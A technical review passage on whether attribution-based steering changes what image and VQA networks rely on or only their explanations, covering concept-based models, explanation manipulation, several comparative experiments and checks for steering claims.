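Another approach makes a model's concepts readable from the start, so developers do not have to search for them afterwards. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text with them. A module between the model's main layers and its output represents these concepts, and the model's score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the module and a remainder. Developers can strengthen or weaken a concept in the finished model without retraining.

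Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, adding the concept module made training somewhat less efficient, but the loss in efficiency did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied on them more.

Besides the named concepts, the module contains concepts that the model learned without labels, and some information bypasses the module altogether. Even with a penalty on a named concept, the model could therefore still use the same information through the unlabeled concepts or from outside the module.

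## Whether steering changes the model or only its explanations

Training can lower a steering loss by making a network rely on different features, or by changing its attributions while it goes on using the same ones. Most steering methods train on attributions directly, so better-looking attributions afterwards do not show which of these happened. Studies of steered networks can measure four things. Accuracy on a shifted test and reliance on wanted and unwanted features describe the network's behaviour. The other two describe its explanations:

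- **Plausibility** is how well an attribution agrees with a human rationale, such as the outline of an object.
- **Fidelity** is how well an attribution agrees with what the network actually uses.

If a skin-lesion network relies entirely on a coloured patch and its heatmap highlights the patch, the heatmap has high fidelity but low plausibility. If training then moves the heatmap to the mole without changing how the network predicts, plausibility rises and fidelity falls.

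### How an attribution can move on its own

Classifiers usually compute a score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Let x be 1 if an image contains a coloured patch and 0 otherwise. A network has a benign score of 3x and a melanoma score of 0. Subtracting 3x from both scores has this effect:

| | Benign score | Melanoma score | Probability of benign, with patch | Gradient of benign score |
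|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3x | 0 | 95% | 3 |
| After | 0 | −3x | 95% | 0 |

A penalty on the gradient of the benign score has fallen to zero, yet the network relies on the patch exactly as before on every possible image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every score changes the scores' gradients without affecting the probabilities. A penalty on the gradients of probabilities, or of the difference between two scores, does not have this loophole.

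Redundancy allows another kind of change. In the example with two copies of the same information, adding a·(x1 − x2) to the output changes the gradients from (w1, w2) to (w1 + a, w2 − a). Predictions on ordinary data stay the same because x1 and x2 are always equal there. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version. Suppose the data vary in only d of the D directions in which inputs could vary. Then for any classifier, there is another with the same outputs on all the data whose gradients match almost any chosen pattern. On a suitable scale, the mean squared difference from that pattern is at most d/D.

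Unlike the change to the softmax scores, this one affects the network's behaviour, because the network will respond differently if one of the two sensors breaks. An expert may even want this change, but ordinary test data cannot reveal it. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues propose more robust explanations that keep only the part of the gradient along the data. For the two copies, this gives (0.5, 0.5) for every pair of weights that predicts perfectly. Such an explanation is hard to manipulate, but it doesn't show how much the network relies on x1 rather than x2.

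Explanations are also easy to change in practice. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three image classifiers with the prediction loss plus a term for their heatmaps, the same form as many steering losses. The heatmaps changed across the whole ImageNet validation set, for instance to highlight the edges of the picture instead of the object, while accuracy fell by only about 2%. Training against one attribution method often changed the results of others too, so agreement between several methods does not prove that an explanation is right. This manipulation was deliberate, but a steering loss can also fall when only the explanation changes and the model still relies on the same features.

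### One experiment with all four measures

The 2026 comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues measured all four. They pasted pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, and trained networks to recognise which of ten kinds of clothing each image showed. They then added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner (patch)
- a background photograph from a class linked to the clothing
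- a colour cast over the whole image (colour)

The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test it matched 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Each data set had 20,000 training images and 5,000 images for each test. The team trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet.

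They compared four steering terms. Two were the sufficiency and uncertainty losses described earlier, which use images of the clothing alone and images with the clothing covered, respectively. The other two act on input gradients. Invariance penalises attribution outside the clothing, and alignment rewards similarity between the attributions and the outline of the clothing. They also trained networks with all four terms together.

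The sufficiency term raised average accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 percentage points. The invariance and alignment terms raised it by at most 1.6 points, but they increased the share of attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 points. Accuracy improved mainly where the shortcut was strong, and these gains often came with some loss of accuracy on images that still contained the shortcut. Without a shortcut, steering made no notable difference. The terms' benefits did not add up when the terms were combined.

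Part of the gain in plausibility follows from the design. The invariance loss is the share of attribution outside the clothing, and the main measure of plausibility is the share inside it, so training directly optimised this measure for input gradients. The team therefore also computed plausibility with five other attribution methods. The gains carried over well to two methods based on gradients, but were weaker and less consistent for three that remove parts of the image. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) also reports that training on one kind of explanation mainly improves explanations of that kind.

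### Measuring reliance without attributions

To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues showed each network two kinds of simplified image. One contained only the clothing on a plain background, and the other contained only the shortcut. The foreground-preference score is the difference in accuracy:

Φ = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

A network that scores 60% on clothing alone and 80% on the shortcut alone has a Φ of −20 points. If both accuracies halve, to 30% and 40%, Φ rises to −10 even though the network has become worse at recognising clothing. The uncertainty term sometimes lowered both accuracies, so the researchers report them alongside Φ.

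Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the clothing, mainly for patches and for strongly linked backgrounds. But its training images showed clothing on a plain background, like the images in this test, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with such images. The gains on the shifted test are better evidence because that test's images have ordinary backgrounds.

Colour was harder to correct because removing the background leaves the tint on the clothing, just as it left the blue tint on the waterbirds. Attribution penalties have the same weakness, because a network can rely entirely on the tint in the clothing pixels while all its attribution falls in the right place. Invariance and alignment were more competitive with sufficiency on colour, but their gains were still small.

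### Why fidelity followed neither

Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing pixels step by step, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the opposite order. If an attribution is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. The score is:

Σi (Li − Mi) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

n is the number of steps. Mi is 1 if the original prediction is unchanged after i steps of removing the most relevant pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Li is the same for removing the least relevant pixels first. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the factors are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If removing the most relevant pixels first changes the prediction at step 1, and removing the least relevant first changes it only at step 4, the score is about 1.55. If removing the most relevant pixels first instead changes it only at step 3,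 the score drops to about 0.13.

Invariance and alignment sometimes improved fidelity, but less consistently than they improved plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered fidelity in ResNet18. With the background shortcut at 95%, sufficiency improved both accuracy on the shifted test and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. With the patch shortcut at 95%, the combined terms improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility but lowered fidelity.

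Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that steering shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The drop with sufficiency may also have occurred because these networks had learned to predict from images with large parts replaced by a plain colour, which could make their predictions change less when pixels are replaced. A version of the test that added noise to the pixels gave similar results, which is some evidence against this possibility.

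High fidelity isn't evidence of good features either, because an unsteered network that relies on the patch can have a perfectly faithful heatmap that highlights the patch.

### Limits of the comparison

The choice of the steering weight λ complicates the results. The team tried five values from 0.05 to 1, with five training runs each. The main text reports the value with the highest accuracy on the shifted test, but an appendix describes tuning λ on the validation set. Choosing the best of five values on the test images makes every term look somewhat better than it is, and even a useless term could show a small gain.

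The attribution terms may also have been too weak. Ross and colleagues recommended keeping the penalty within about a factor of ten of the prediction loss. In this comparison the invariance loss was sometimes a hundredth of it, especially in the transformer, and λ never exceeded 1. The researchers reply that small values of λ already changed the attributions and larger ones added little. So λ was large enough to change the explanations, but a larger value might still have changed the model's behaviour.

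Dembinsky and colleagues also note that the images are artificial, that training used only input gradients as attributions, and that nobody tuned the four weights of the combined version together. The results therefore do not cover methods such as R4, which penalises the largest gradient near each example. The researchers question whether tests that replace pixels measure the right kind of fidelity for steered networks. They suggest next training on deliberately uninformative rationales, to see how far explanations can diverge from behaviour.

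### Better heatmaps without better predictions

Viviano and colleagues had already found that attributions and accuracy can change independently in medical imaging. In one experiment, networks learned to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospitals. 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital in training and from the other in testing. A second experiment used the same design for pneumonia, but with X-rays taken from the front or the back in place of the two hospitals. The masks for the heart images excluded only the edges of the picture, while the pneumonia images had boxes around the disease.

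The table shows AUC on the shifted test, where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between the rationale and the strongest input gradients, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Hidden layers matched with and without masking | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
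| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Penalty on the difference between class scores | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, the method with the best overlap did no better than chance on the shifted test, with an AUC of 0.49, while the most accurate method had less overlap than ordinary training. An AUC of 0.49 is still better than 0.20, because the network no longer relied on the camera position, which was misleading on that test, but it had not learned to recognise the disease.

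In artificial images where the shortcut was a box in a corner, better attributions did accompany better predictions. Viviano and colleagues suggest that masks are less effective on real X-rays because misleading features can also lie inside the mask. They caution that their samples were small and the shifts large. The methods could also worsen predictions when there was no shift. When the two hospitals had equal shares of patients with enlarged hearts, matching the hidden layers lowered the AUC for that condition from 0.93 to 0.63.

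### When plausibility goes with accuracy

Ying and colleagues, whose four losses Dembinsky and colleagues adapted, studied how plausibility relates to accuracy in their question-answering models. Across models, average plausibility had a correlation of only 0.14 ± 0.19 with test accuracy. They then grouped 4 million individual predictions by the fidelity of their explanations.

Among the most faithful explanations, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when the explanation was also among the most plausible, and about 12.5% of the time when it was among the least plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. This fits the idea that a model is right when it uses the evidence people would use. It does not prove that making explanations more plausible improves answers, since an easy scene could produce both a right answer and a plausible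 explanation.

The full method was the most accurate on the shifted test, but its explanations were less plausible than those from ordinary training. The rank correlation between its attributions and the annotations was 0.23, compared with 0.29 for ordinary training. Alignment alone raised accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%, slightly more than training on the marked objects did. Attribution losses can therefore sometimes improve predictions by more than Dembinsky and colleagues found. This could be because Ying and colleagues scored whole objects instead of pixels, and their shifted test changed the mix of questions instead of breaking a visual shortcut.

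They also tested whether measures of reliance can replace a shifted test. Accuracy on ordinary test data correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted test. Adding three measures of how models respond to altered images gave a correlation of 0.852, so they did not improve the forecast.

### Gains that do not need the right rationale

Even a large gain on a shifted test may have nothing to do with the expert's knowledge. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods that train a model to be more sensitive to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant to a question. The test data had different common answers from the training data, so a model that guessed from the question alone would do badly. For one of the methods, HINT, they replaced the human rationales with irrelevant or random ones. Accuracy in per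 cent was:

| Training | Training data | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| HINT with human rationales | 73.9 | 48.2 |
| HINT with irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 |
| HINT with random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 |
| Penalty on all answers, right or wrong | 78.0 | 48.9 |

Shrestha and colleagues found that random regions worked as well as human rationales, and so did a penalty that used no rationales and applied to only 1% of the training data. The second method gave similar results. They conclude that all these versions helped by making the models fit the training data less closely, so they forgot some of the common answers. Human rationales improved the attributions somewhat, but for 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones.

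The full method of Ying and colleagues passed this test, as described earlier. Dembinsky and colleagues did not include random rationales, so some of their reported gains could come from a general effect of the extra loss.

### A target derived from physics

Targets based on the process that produced the data may work better than object outlines, which show where an object is but not which of its pixels contain the evidence. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find a crack's tip in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface moves under load. An ordinary network mainly used the crack's path, where the measurements often contain errors. The region around the tip is more informative, because standard equations of fracture mechanics describe the stress there.

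The team fitted these equations to each measurement and used the resulting stress field as the target for the network's heatmap. One version of the target marked high stress as 1 and everything else as 0, and another faded gradually. As controls, two misleading targets directed the heatmap to the corners of the image. The team trained ten networks for each target and ten without one, with λ = 2 for all the steered networks:

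| Target | Prediction loss | Reliability on a different specimen | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress, 0 or 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| High stress, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The deletion score measures how well a prediction holds up when the most relevant areas are removed, so a lower score means higher fidelity. Both physical targets improved predictions and fidelity, while the misleading targets made fidelity worse than before steering. This is good evidence that the content of the target mattered. One misleading target still gave a slightly lower loss than no target, probably because it also drew the network away from the errors along the crack.

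The evidence for better performance on new specimens is weaker. The graded target came from the same physics as the other target but gave the lowest reliability, with large differences between runs. Reliability is only the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected area, so a network that marks one area in the wrong place counts as reliable. The researchers used the same validation images to choose each network's best point in training and to report its loss, so all the losses look better than they would in use.

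Dembinsky and colleagues cite this study as evidence that attribution losses can be useful when the rationale has a causal basis. However, Talies and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find tasks where existing knowledge provides an attribution target without manual annotation.

### Checks for a steering claim

These studies suggest several checks for any claim that steering has changed which features a network uses:

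1. **Test on shifted and ordinary data.** Choose λ on separate images, and report training accuracy too, since a large drop can mean that steering only made the network fit less closely.
2. **Repeat the training with wrong rationales.** Random or misleading rationales should not work as well as the expert's.
3. **Remove or change each feature.** The alterations should differ from those used in training, so that the network cannot pass because it is familiar with them.
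4. **Use a different attribution method from the one in training.** Measure its fidelity before interpreting its plausibility.

The way a study changes the features also affects what it can show. A cue-conflict test combines features that point to different classes, such as a waterbird on land, and records which one determines the network's prediction. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that this shows which feature prevails when the two conflict, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppresses shape, texture or colour separately and measures the loss in accuracy.

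The two tests can make the same change look very different. Suppose the bird adds 2.4 to the log-odds of the right class and its usual background adds 2.6. Steering changes these to 2.6 and 2.4. In a conflict test, the network's predictions switch from always matching the background to always matching the bird. But when the background is missing, its confidence in the right class rises only from 92% to 93%. As Srinivas and Fleuret recommend, such tests should measure probabilities or accuracy, because pre-softmax scores can change without affecting predictions.

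Claims that a network relies more on an encouraged feature need further checks, and researchers have tested far fewer of them. Better accuracy on a shifted test shows that the network relies less on the shortcut, but the network may have switched to a third feature instead of the encouraged one. A stronger test would keep the encouraged feature informative and make all other known features uninformative. Studies should also compare the encouraged feature's influence with that of the others, because an unlimited reward can inflate the influence of several features at once. They should also check the direction of that influence, for example whether a ragged border raises or lowers the predicted risk of melanoma.

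Testing whether a network uses a feature such as asymmetry requires edited images, because the feature has no region of its own. For example, researchers could replace one half of a mole with a mirror image of the other half. If the network uses asymmetry as dermatologists do, this should lower the predicted risk for asymmetric moles. The same edit should barely change the prediction for moles that are already nearly symmetric, which would show that the network is not simply reacting to signs of editing.
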